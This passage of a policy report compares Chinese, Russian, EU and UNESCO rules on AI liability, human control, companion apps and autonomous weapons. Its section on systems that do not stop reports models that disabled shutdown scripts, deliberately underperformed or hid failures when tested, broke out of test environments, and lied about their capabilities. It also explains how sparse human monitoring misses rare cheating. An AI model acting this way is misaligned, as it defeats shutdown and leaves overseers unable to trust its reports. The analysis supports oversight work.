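The president's council on civil legislation refused to support the draft on 23 April 2026. The government submitted a much narrower bill on 25 June, as reported in Ведомости's *Правительство внесло в Госдуму законопроект о поддержке развития ИИ* (2026), and the State Duma passed it less than two weeks later. The new bill left out the provisions on liability. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), another law firm's briefing, attributes this to the council's criticism that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright.

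Anton Nemkin, a member of the Duma, gave the government newspaper a different explanation. He said legislators had deliberately avoided overloading the law with detail and did not want Russia to lose the global technology race. Both explanations may be true, since deleting a disputed article is also the quickest way to pass a bill. In the same report, *Госдума приняла закон об искусственном интеллекте*, Kulikov and Kapranov (2026) joked that the neural network was no longer a "trembling creature" but "has the right", a line from *Crime and Punishment*. The law gives no rights to neural networks and no new rights to people harmed by them.

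The July law therefore leaves claims to the Civil Code, which has three rules that could apply:

- Under Article 1064, a person who causes harm must pay unless they prove that they were not at fault. This is still a fault rule, but it is kinder to victims than the one in Liang's case because the defendant has to produce the evidence.
- Under Article 1079, the owner of a source of increased danger is strictly liable.
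- Under Article 1095, a consumer can recover for injury or damage to property that results from defective goods or services, or from wrong information about them, regardless of fault.

A paying patient would probably rely on Article 1095 and treat the chatbot's advice as part of a defective service. A pedestrian run over by a delivery robot would rely on Article 1079. Both would be taking a risk by suing, because BGP Litigation noted in spring 2026 that Russian courts had not ruled on how to trace harm through a chain of AI companies.

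Officials know that the question is open. Oleg Kipkaev of the Prosecutor General's Office told a meeting at the Federation Council in September that AI itself bears no responsibility, so the law should clearly distinguish the responsibilities of the developer, the organisation that introduced the system and the person who used the result. *В Генпрокуратуре предложили разделять ответственность разработчиков и пользователей ИИ* (Litvinov, 2026) reports that he also warned against holding people formally answerable for decisions they had no real power to change. A doctor who must approve 200 AI diagnoses a day is in roughly that position, and holding her liable for each error would punish her for the hospital's staffing decisions.

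Meanwhile, the council on civil legislation set up a working group on AI in July with copyright as its priority, according to Orlov (2026), in *Павел Крашенинников объяснил, чем займется рабочая группа по регулированию ИИ*. In November the council considered Civil Code amendments on training models with protected works, which Парламентская газета covered in *Для обучения нейросетей предложили ввести правила использования авторских произведений* (2026). Russia may therefore get a clear rule on using authors' works as training data before it gets one on harm to patients.

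### Europe's answer for defective software

The European Union considered both fault-based and strict liability and kept strict liability. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have kept fault as the basis for liability but made it easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year.

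The EU's new product liability directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product even when people use it over the internet, whereas the Hangzhou court classed a chatbot as a service. The manufacturer is strictly liable if a defect causes death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property or loss of data. The victim must prove the defect and the causal link, but a court can presume either if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

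A manufacturer can generally still avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, so Liang could not have used it to claim for a missed university application. He would have had to rely on national contract or negligence law, and again show a loss.

### One injury under four rules

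An example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A private clinic offers patients a chatbot it built on another company's model. A patient asks whether she can take a new painkiller with her blood thinner. The chatbot wrongly tells her she can, and she suffers internal bleeding. Her hospital bills and lost wages come to 100,000 yuan. She has done nothing wrong, and the example ignores legal costs.

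Under **Chinese fault liability**, the patient bears the whole loss of 100 if the clinic took the care that a court expects of a medical service. If she proves that the clinic never tested the chatbot on common drug combinations, a court could find it at fault, and the clinic would then pay her 100. Her claim is stronger than Liang's because she has a physical injury and can show what it cost. But if ten patients each lose 100 and only three can prove fault, the group recovers 300 of the 1,000 it lost.

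Under the Russian draft, a firm that uses another company's model is an operator, and it is also a service owner if it offers the service to outside users, according to KKMP's guide for businesses. The clinic would have been both. If a court put 30% of the fault on the clinic and 70% on the developer, each would pay that share of the patient's loss. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the patient would get only the clinic's 30%. If neither company should have known of the danger, she would get nothing.

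Sukhanov favours **strict and joint liability**. The patient can demand 100 from the clinic without proving carelessness. The clinic can then claim 70 from the developer, and if the developer is bankrupt, the clinic bears that loss. This seems fair, because the clinic chose the developer and could have required it to carry insurance, while the patient had probably never heard of the developer.

If the chatbot is a quasi-subject with limited legal personality, it pays from its own fund of 40, in place of the clinic and the developer. Even if the fund pays without proof of fault, the patient recovers only 40 of the 100 lost.

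| Rule | Who pays | Patient receives | Patient's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese fault liability, no fault proved | Nobody | 0 | 100 |
| Chinese fault liability, clinic at fault | Clinic: 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Russian draft, neither company should have known | Nobody | 0 | 100 |
| Russian draft, both at fault and solvent | Clinic: 30, developer: 70 | 100 | 0 |
| Russian draft, both at fault, developer bankrupt | Clinic: 30 | 30 | 70 |
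| Strict and joint liability, developer bankrupt | Clinic: 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Quasi-subject with a fund of 40 | The chatbot's fund: 40 | 40 | 60 |

The patient does worst when the AI system is treated as a tool and nobody is at fault. She would be better off if it were treated as a quasi-subject. Opponents of legal personality for AI often warn that it would leave victims unpaid, and they are right when the alternative is strict liability. But when the alternative is a fault rule, a company that took proper care owes her nothing, so she may still do better with a claim against a poorly funded AI system.

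Clause 3.2 of Russia's code requires a human or a company to answer for everything that results from an AI system's operation, and China's norms make humans ultimately responsible. Neither rule necessarily requires compensation for every harm, since a clinic can answer for an accident by explaining it, apologising and fixing the chatbot. But a patient who read clause 3.2 would probably expect compensation, and only strict liability would reliably provide it.

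The main argument against strict liability is its cost, which varies a lot between services. If the clinic's chatbot causes a loss of 100,000 yuan in one conversation out of 10,000, strict liability costs the clinic an average of 10 yuan per conversation. A clinic that charges a few hundred yuan for a consultation can pay that or insure against it. The provider of a general-purpose chatbot with the same error rate could not, because most of its users pay nothing. It therefore makes sense to require proof of fault from somebody like Liang, who asked a free chatbot about a university, but to hold a clinic strictly liable for the medical advice its chatbot gives patients.

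## What safety duties follow from insisting on human control?

The codes make people responsible for AI because a machine cannot be responsible for itself, so people must be able to supervise and stop it. A hospital, for example, can fairly be held responsible for a diagnostic system only if its staff can overrule it and switch it off. Article 3 of China's 2021 norms requires human control at all times. China has since made some of these requirements binding, while Russia's are still mostly advisory. The binding rules largely depend on systems stopping when told to, but some models did not stop when told to in recent tests.

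### Ethics review in China, step by step

In spring 2026 China's industry ministry and nine other departments issued measures on the ethics review of AI projects. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes a full English translation, dates them to 3 April. A briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), gives 20 March, probably because the departments signed the text before they published it.

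Take a company that wants to build a system that adjusts patients' insulin doses by itself. It would go through these steps:

1. The company sets up an ethics committee with experts in AI, its applications, ethics and law. If it has no suitable committee, it hires an outside service centre.
2. The project's leader submits a plan that covers the algorithms, data sources, tests and expected users. The application also includes a risk assessment, an emergency plan and a written promise to follow ethical rules.
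3. At least five committee members meet and judge the project against six criteria.
4. Within 30 days of accepting the application, the committee approves the project, asks for changes or refuses. It can take longer over complex cases. A leader who disagrees has three working days to appeal, but the appeal goes to the same committee.
5. Automated insulin dosing is on a list of high-risk work, so the provincial authorities or a ministry organise a group of experts to re-examine the committee's opinion. They have another 30 days.
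6. The committee checks the project again, as a rule at least every six months. For work that is not on the list, the interval is up to 12 months. The committee can suspend or end a project if the risks change.

Projects no riskier than daily life can use a simplified procedure with two reviewers. In a public emergency, the whole review should take no more than 72 hours.

The six criteria are human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceability and privacy. Traceability requires logs of what happened at each stage. Controllability comes closest to a duty of human control. The committee asks whether the system can cope with extreme conditions and interference, whether users can "control, guide, and intervene" in its basic operation, and whether the company has plans for monitoring and emergencies. A nurse would therefore need a way to override a wrong insulin dose. The committee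 does not have to ask whether the system would accept the override. This omission matters far more for an agent that can edit its own settings than for an insulin controller, where it hardly matters.

The measures probably require an ethics committee only where an organisation's research touches ethically sensitive fields. Article 9 refers to the 2023 general rules on science ethics review, *科技伦理审查办法（试行）*, which require a committee only in that case. A small firm that develops a spelling checker, for example, probably doesn't need one. Geopolitechs summarises the duty more broadly, as applying to every university, research institute and company that develops AI.

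### What the high-risk list leaves out

The annex to the measures lists three kinds of work that need expert re-examination:

- systems that integrate humans and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise society
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

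The list sorts systems mainly by where people will use them and how they may affect users or society, and it has no threshold for general capability. An office agent that writes code and books travel does not obviously belong on it, even if it could break into another company's servers. A general-purpose chatbot might qualify because it can influence opinion, but the experts would then have little reason to ask whether it obeys a shutdown command.

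Article 26 also lets a project skip expert re-examination if it already needs registration or approval under the rules on generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media, and if those procedures cover ethics. This spares companies a duplicate review, but it may exempt many of the most widely used models. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, describes China's early AI rules as focused on extending existing controls on internet content. Checking whether a chatbot produces banned content does not show whether it would conceal a failed task.

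Even a thorough committee usually has a conflict of interest because it belongs to the organisation whose project it reviews. Before the new measures, Zhao Jingwu (2025) complained in *人工智能科技伦理审查制度的体系化建构* that ethics review in China was often an empty formality with unclear scope, criteria and procedures. The 2026 measures address part of this complaint by setting deadlines and listing criteria, but they do less to make review independent. The outside experts judge whether the committee's opinion was compliant and reasonable, and they can do this from documents without running the system.

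The measures are binding, although Yao (2026) calls them a "pilot guideline" in *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily. They set no fines of their own, and Article 32 leaves punishment to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. It is unclear what penalty a company would face if it never wrote an emergency plan but broke none of those laws.

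### Machines that imitate a personality

Human control also means that users can leave. China's 2021 norms only recommend this, but since 15 July 2026 the law has required it of AI that imitates a human personality and keeps up an emotional relationship with the user. The internet regulator's draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）*, dates from December 2025. The regulator and four other bodies issued the final text on 10 April 2026. The law firm City-Yuwa has translated the final text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*.

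The draft applied to any product that imitated human personality, thinking and communication and interacted emotionally with people. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that this could mean only companion apps or virtually all chatbots. The final text is close to the narrower reading. It requires *continuous* emotional interaction and excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research that don't involve it. A question-answering service that a lonely user treats as a friend is still a borderline case.

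Providers of the services that are covered have these duties, among others:

- They must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI and not a human being.
- After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind the user to watch the time. Latham & Watkins' summary links this reminder to signs of addiction, but in City-Yuwa's translation it applies to everyone.
- If a user seems to be growing dependent, they must show a pop-up or similar notice that the conversation comes from an AI.
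- When a user asks to leave, by voice, keyword or button, they must stop promptly and may not keep the conversation going to delay the exit.
- They may not aim to replace users' social contacts, control their psychology or make them addicted.
- They may not offer virtual relatives or partners to minors.
- If a user shows clear signs of suicide or self-harm, they must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

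The rules still allow an adult to have a virtual wife, provided the app makes clear that she is software. This ban on passing a machine off as a person goes further than clause 2.5 of Russia's code, which only encourages disclosure, and only in some cases.

In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, ask what regulators worry about once AI is no longer just a tool but keeps people company. Judging by their final text, regulators worry about what happens to those people. Even the duty to announce the end of a service in advance protects users who have grown attached to a companion. The company can still delete the companion whenever it likes, so by the four questions from the start of this report, the companion is still a tool.

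The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, a company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, pays between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. If users' lives or health have suffered, the maximum is 200,000 yuan, or 0.2 yuan per user for an app with a million registered users. The authorities can also order the company to stop the service, which is a much stronger threat than the fine.

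### Supervision and "general" AI in Russia's code

Clause 3.1 of Russia's *AI Ethics Code* calls for "comprehensive human supervision of any AI system", to an extent that depends on the system's purpose. Its two examples are recording important human decisions and keeping logs of how the system operates. These records help investigators after an accident but don't stop a system while it is doing damage.

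Under the same clause, AI actors should also let a person cancel "and (or)" prevent socially and legally significant decisions, where this is reasonable. The choice between the two matters when a decision can't be reversed. A right to cancel is good enough for a loan applicant, because the bank can reverse a wrongful refusal the next day. With a driverless lorry, only prevention helps, because a collision can't be undone. An ethics officer can't tell from the clause which of the two a given system needs.

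Clause 1.5 encourages a risk assessment of critical applications by a neutral third party or an official body. But the assessment must not harm the system's performance or security, and it must protect trade secrets. A developer could probably cite these conditions to refuse an assessor's request.

Clause 2.9 has the code's most ambitious heading, "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AI systems". Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system improves itself or builds a better successor, which then does the same. The text under the heading does not mention recursive self-improvement, but encourages AI actors to cooperate in finding out how people might build "universal ('general') AI systems" and in preventing the threats these could pose. It also places "the use of 'general' AI technologies" under state control.

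The word "use" leaves a gap, because a company could let a model redesign itself in a laboratory for months before anybody used the result, and the most dangerous period might be over by then. An industry code also cannot give the state any powers. Russia's 2026 AI law could have done so, but its security and documentation duties do not apply to a company that builds a general-purpose model and wants neither the "sovereign" nor the "national" label.

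Still, the drafters saw the problem early. The rest of the code works best for systems with a fixed job, and clause 4.1 requires AI actors to use a system only for its intended purpose and in its prescribed subject area. A general system has no prescribed subject area, which may be why the drafters gave it a separate clause.

### Systems that do not stop when told

China's most detailed official account of disobedient AI is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, released it on 14 September, and the internet regulator guided the work, according to the state news agency's announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework is guidance, with advice for developers, operators and users and an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents. An editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks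 necessary* (2026) attributes it to the Chinese government, which makes it sound more like law than it is.

It lists "behaviour that deviates from expectations" among the safety risks of models. To complete a task, a model may break rules, take permissions and resources that nobody gave it, deceive the people who test it, hide its abilities or refuse instructions. A box in the text describes three kinds of incident from industry reports:

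- Some models kept working after users ordered them to stop, for instance by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some noticed that they were in a test and then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done.
- Some broke out of their test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score.

The last item matches the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The problem extends to Chinese models. AsiaOne's *China's AI agents can lie and scheme* (2026) reports that agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot lied about their capabilities in one case this year, and that agents running on Chinese models have also evaded restrictions and concealed failures.

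The framework's second edition already warned of systems escaping control, but more speculatively. According to China Daily (2025), it could not rule out that AI might one day become self-aware and try to break free. The incidents in the new edition do not require self-awareness, since a model that disables a shutdown script may simply be pursuing a task it cannot finish once switched off.

Human supervisors can easily miss such behaviour when it is rare. Suppose a firm's agent performs 1,000 tasks a day and cheats in 1% of them, or ten. A supervisor who reads 50 random records a day will find a case about once every two days, if the records show the cheating at all. If the agent cheated in half its tasks, the same supervisor would see about 25 cases a day and would surely raise the alarm. When an agent misbehaves less often, its supervisor gets less practice at spotting trouble and has more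 reason to stop looking. A firm could still meet clause 3.1 of Russia's code by keeping perfect logs, even if hardly anyone read them.

### Danger without blame

A code that denies the machine moral agency can still plan for a machine that acts against instructions. The case for this view is short:

1. Safety duties depend on what harm a thing might do and on who could prevent it.
2. Neither of these depends on whether anyone could blame the thing itself.
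3. So a code can refuse to blame a machine and still require people to guard against it.

Engineers have long guarded against loss of control without assigning duties to the machine. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, compared definitions of "loss of control" in AI with those in aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity. Pilots can lose control of an aircraft, so regulators require stall warnings and train pilots to recover.

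The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because some models change their behaviour when they notice a test, as TC260's framework acknowledges. An inspector who thinks of a model as an ordinary machine may therefore trust a good test result too much. Inspectors need to treat the model as an agent in the engineers' sense, one that may respond to being tested, but they can do so without deciding whether it is a moral agent.

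The framework states in its section on cyberattacks that an agent with a legitimate task may spontaneously form an intention to attack. Elsewhere it divides responsibility for safety among developers, service providers and users, and assigns none to the agent. These positions are compatible if "intention" simply means that the agent selected the attack as a step in its plan, which is what a defender needs to know, although lawyers normally connect intention with guilt. Russia's code similarly bans systems "capable of purposefully causing harm" in clause 2.4, while clause 3.2 keeps all responsibility with people and organisations.

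Commentators describe the Hugging Face incident in very different ways, but their descriptions imply similar precautions. Gardels, in *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, writes that the model "went rogue by its own reasoning", while the Chinese commentator Zhong Yan compared the models to a cheating exam candidate. Under either description, the test environment needed stronger containment.

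The codes tend to treat the right to stop a machine as a matter of permission, but the view also has a practical consequence for how the stop is built. A shutdown script that an agent can edit works only as long as the agent doesn't change it. An external stop, such as cancelling the agent's passwords or cutting off its server, works whatever the agent is trying to do. Human control in the codes' sense therefore requires an external stop for any agent capable of defeating the script.

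### Does the tool picture make regulators look only at misuse?

Critics of treating AI as a tool can accept all this and still object that regulators who see it that way will overlook such precautions in practice. These regulators will naturally ask who is using the tool and for what, so their rules will concentrate on bad users and bad uses. Such rules miss the danger when an agent breaks into a server to finish a legitimate task for a well-meaning user.

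The opening of TC260's chapter on risks gives this worry some support. It calls AI a "technical tool" for raising productivity when it mentions misuse and abuse, but a separate clause, on the possibility that AI may escape human control, describes it as a science that imitates and extends human intelligence.

Xin Yanyan (2026) makes a related criticism of American law in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, which compares laws in New York and California with China's draft rules on human-like AI. She argues that the American laws treat AI as a value-neutral tool, leave users to decide what kind of relationship they want with it, and intervene only in extreme cases such as suicide and self-harm. In her view, the Chinese draft recognises that users are vulnerable and tries to build values into the design.

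Hers is a good argument against calling AI neutral, but not against calling it a tool in the sense used here, which concerns only who is responsible. A slot machine is a tool in that sense, though it is hardly neutral, because somebody designed it to keep people playing. Under the Chinese rules on AI companions, the company is likewise responsible for a manipulative design, even if no user has misused anything.

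Official Chinese writing also supports the critics less than the word "tool" might suggest. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern in the framework's second edition about both the abuse of open-source models and loss of control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks Anthropic's researchers warn about. The framework's third edition makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles, and its preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself recursively. The heading of Russia's clause 2.9 also mentions recursive self-improvement, but the text of the clause does not address it.

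Qing Yuan's November essay in Qiushi is more mixed. It calls the possible escape of frontier models more alarming than deepfakes or attacks on infrastructure, and argues that traditional assessments cannot predict what advanced agents will be able to do. An extract on Qiushi's website repeated both points on 27 November. But the essay's concrete examples are all of misuse, such as forged recordings of politicians and automated attacks on water and power systems. Its main remedy is a system of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response that prevents abuse and keeps AI under human control. TC260's framework has an almost identical sentence, so the wording is probably an official formula. Neither version of the sentence explains what monitors should look for in a model that hides its behaviour.

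The critics are on firmer ground with the binding rules, as a comparison of their legal force shows:

| Document | What people must or should do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| China's ethical norms (2021) | Keep AI under human control and let people halt it | Advice |
| China's ethics review measures (2026) | Check that users can intervene | Binding, with penalties from other laws |
| China's rules on human-like AI (2026) | Disclose the machine and let users leave | Binding, with fines of up to 200,000 yuan |
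| TC260's framework (2026) | Guard against agents that break rules or refuse to stop | Advice |
| Russia's code, clause 3.1 (2021) | Supervise every AI system | Advice |
| Russia's code, clause 2.9 (2021) | Put the use of "general" AI under state control | Advice |
| Russia's AI law (2026) | Secure and document sovereign and national models | Binding from March 2027, for developers that want a label |

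The documents that discuss disobedient systems most directly are all advisory, as are the safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies signed in 2024. The December 2025 draft on human-like AI mentioned preventing "abuse and loss of control", but the final text drops the phrase from the corresponding article. This is only weak evidence of a change of mind, because the Chinese word for loss of control, *shikong*, can also mean that a situation gets out of hand, and an AI system is unlikely to escape human control in a companion app.

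This gap may come from timing rather than from treating AI as a tool. Regulators usually make binding rules for harms that have already reached the public, and users became dependent on companion apps well before an agent broke into Hugging Face. Standards committees can also write about a new danger within months, while ten departments need longer to agree on a duty. If timing is the cause, binding rules on disobedient agents should follow within a year or two. If they don't, the critics' explanation will be more plausible.

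China could start without a new law. The ministries can change the list of projects that need expert re-examination at any time, and they could add any system able to act for long periods on computers outside its developer's control, whatever its purpose. They would also have to narrow the exemption in Article 26, which would otherwise let many of these systems skip re-examination. The experts could then ask for proof that somebody can cut off the system's access from outside, and for a shutdown test in which the system has an unfinished task and therefore a reason to keep running.

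## Does agreement that AI is a tool make a treaty on advanced AI easier?

Agreement that AI is a tool makes a treaty only slightly easier. Most governments already accept that people and organisations must answer for what AI does, so negotiators don't have to debate whether the machine is responsible. But the parties to the main treaty on conventional weapons agreed on this in 2019, and in November 2026 they still could not agree to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. They disagree about how much control people must keep, and some fear losing ground to rivals that don't limit their own weapons.

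### What UNESCO's members agreed

In November 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a voluntary Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. Under paragraph 68, governments that write liability rules should keep ultimate responsibility with natural or legal persons, and "AI systems should not be given legal personality themselves". Russia and China both accepted this provision. The United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, took part in the negotiations only as an observer. It rejoined UNESCO in 2023 but has announced that it will leave again at the end of 2026.

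An early draft, quoted in the online forum post *Legal personality & AI systems*, was stricter. In it, governments were also told not to let anyone delegate responsibility to an AI system, much as in clause 3.2 of Russia's code. The final text replaces that ban with the word "ultimate", which brings it closer to China's norms.

The post objects that the clause would prevent anyone from creating a legal entity run entirely by software, although a company is already a kind of artificial agent. The final wording may not go that far. Paragraph 35 allows responsibility to rest with "existing legal entities", so a country could register an ordinary company and put an AI system in charge of it without giving the system any status. A treaty that copied the clause would have the same gap. Some person or company would always be formally responsible, but it might be a company in which no human understood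 what the software was doing.

The ban on legal personality caused little trouble in the negotiations. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), experts spent more than 40 hours that spring on over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs, and there was "strong consensus" to keep the ban. Only Japan recorded a reservation. It wanted to leave the question open because there was no international consensus and the question might matter later. The rapporteur's account of this clause mentions neither Russia nor China, so presumably both were content with it.

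Russia, with Iran, also wanted to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights and to tie open data to domestic legislation. Russia objected to the term "gender diversity" and wanted to remove a mention of "local customs and religious traditions". The last request is odd because the Russian government now plans to test AI models for traditional values.

Russia's most relevant objection was that the draft put too much emphasis on evaluation. It wanted UNESCO to offer its methods for assessing AI's ethical impact and countries' readiness only on request. *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Abramova, Milyaeva et al., 2021), an overview from the Russian foreign ministry's university, reports that monitoring and assessment drew more expert comments than any other issue because the proposed mechanism was unclear. So even though the text was voluntary, states found it harder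 to agree on who may inspect their use of AI than on what AI is.

Russian officials have claimed credit for the result. Foreign minister Sergey Lavrov said in December 2021 that Russian experts had helped to draft the Recommendation and that Russia's code was "generally consistent" with it (TASS's *Lavrov noted Russia’s success in promoting AI ethics at UNESCO*). At a Moscow conference in 2023, an official from the president's office went further and called the code an important contribution to the Recommendation, prepared ahead of time. She also warned that AI brings a risk of "losing man as an entity" (Pankova 2023, *Conference Results on “National Experience in Implementing the UNESCO Recommendation*). She was worried that people would cease to be subjects, rather than that machines would become subjects.

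The dates suggest that influence ran at least partly from UNESCO to the Chinese and Russian texts. UNESCO had sent its members a draft by September 2020, a year before China issued its norms and 13 months before Russian companies adopted their code. The 24 independent experts who wrote the draft included Yi Zeng, who wanted people to show empathy towards AI. The direction of influence hardly matters to a negotiator, because borrowed wording is just as easy to reuse.

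### Accountability for autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, are a good test of how much this agreement helps. States have discussed them for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Nobody in the talks has seriously proposed treating them as anything but weapons. National ethics codes don't help here, and Russia's covers only civilian systems.

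In November 2019 the parties, including Russia, China and the United States, endorsed eleven guiding principles. One is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another is that policymakers should not treat the technology as if it were human. If a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, the state that launched it can't excuse itself by saying the drone decided to attack.

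Neither principle settles how much people must know or do before an attack. Suppose two armies each send out a drone for six hours over ten square kilometres, and each drone destroys 12 vehicles. In one army, an operator looks at every vehicle and approves every strike. In the other, a commander chooses the area, the hours and the type of target in advance, and nobody intervenes after that. Both armies can name an accountable officer, so both satisfy the 2019 principle.

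### China's narrow definition

China has said that it would support binding rules on autonomous weapons, but only on a very small class of them. In a paper for the talks in 2018, and again in 2022 when it distinguished "unacceptable" systems from acceptable ones, it listed five characteristics:

- **Lethality:** the weapon carries enough payload to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
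- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate effect:** it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

Most readers take this to mean that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, since one that nobody can stop and that kills indiscriminately is as dangerous to its owner as to the enemy. The law of war already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. On this reading, the drone with the absent commander would be acceptable as long as it had a working recall button and could distinguish a troop carrier from a bus.

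The condition about termination is also hard to apply. Armies jam each other's radio links, and a drone with a recall button can't receive the command if the enemy has cut the link. Jamming is one of the main reasons for making a weapon autonomous, but China's definition does not specify whether a jammed drone counts as impossible to stop or remains acceptable because its designers provided a button.

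The definition has a respectable purpose, because powerful states might sign a ban on something that nobody needs, and they could widen it later. But the ban would leave China free to build nearly everything it might want, including weapons that choose their own targets.

### Russia's case against new law

Russia says that no new treaty is necessary. At the 2026 conference it argued that the existing law of war already governs autonomous weapons, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). It also relied on a paper from 2024, in which it had asked states to balance humanitarian concerns against their defence interests. Its case comes down to this:

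1. The law of war binds people who use weapons, whatever the weapon.
2. An autonomous weapon is a weapon that people use.
3. So the law of war already binds the people who use autonomous weapons.
4. So states don't need a new treaty.

The tool view is the second step of this argument. If an autonomous weapon were a new kind of combatant, existing law would not fit it and states would have to write new rules. Agreement that AI is a tool therefore gives Russia its best reason for refusing a treaty, and also gives treaty supporters wording they can use.

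The argument is weakest where it moves from the third step to the fourth. Blinding lasers are tools too, and the law of war already forbade unnecessary suffering when states banned them in 1995. States wanted a specific rule because the general one left too much room for argument. Most governments at the conference similarly argued that the drafters of the existing law did not have automated targeting in mind. An army must weigh civilian deaths against military advantage before it attacks. The law requires the absent commander to do this, but does not settle whether he can do it six hours ahead for vehicles he will never see.

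Russia has also argued in earlier papers that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes, so it can endorse human control in principle and still reject any particular version of it. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution calling for further talks on these weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it.

### A mandate shrinks overnight

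The CCW's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiating a treaty. They work by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording as it changed:

- Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
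- By Thursday evening, the main parts were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday afternoon, the draft referred to a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
- At about two on Saturday morning, states were to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
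- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but other reports agree with him on the outcome. A group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The Swiss government called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and repeated its call for rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The Russian state agency Sputnik accurately told its Chinese readers that countries had agreed to draw up an instrument regulating the weapons within two years, but left out Russia's part in weakening the agreement.

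Russian and Austrian diplomats disagreed about whether to create legal obligations for their states. None of the wording they disputed concerned the status of the machine, and both sides could have agreed with the quotation in the headline of Stanciuc (2026), *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

Counts of the states that favour binding rules vary with the source and the definition of support. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) put the number at about 100. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots recorded 98 states at the conference that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. In *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026), the same coalition claims 130 supporters worldwide and only about a dozen opponents. The higher figure exceeds the number of parties to the convention, so it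 must include states that had no vote in Geneva.

### What stopped a treaty

The consensus rule is the most visible obstacle. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian, the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons for 30 years. (A 2003 protocol covers clearing unexploded munitions.) Russia used the rule to block the agenda on the first day and keep out observers, including the European Union. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind.

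Even so, a majority vote would not have solved the problem, because other important states besides Russia also resisted. Stanciuc, citing Politico, lists the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel, and reports that the US proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. The list includes Japan and South Korea, which both describe AI as a tool in their national documents, but not China. Whether a government classifies AI as a tool therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether it wants a treaty.

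Military advantage is a better guide to whether a state will accept a treaty on advanced AI than agreement that AI is a tool. Armies have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. A state that is investing heavily in a weapon has little reason to ban it unless it believes its enemies will give it up too.

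Supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. That would avoid the veto and might make the weapons less acceptable. But Russia, China and the United States never joined the mine ban, and in 2025 several of Russia's European neighbours decided to leave it because they feared a Russian attack. The states that matter most might also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, and their neighbours might be reluctant to remain in it.

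### The nuclear exception

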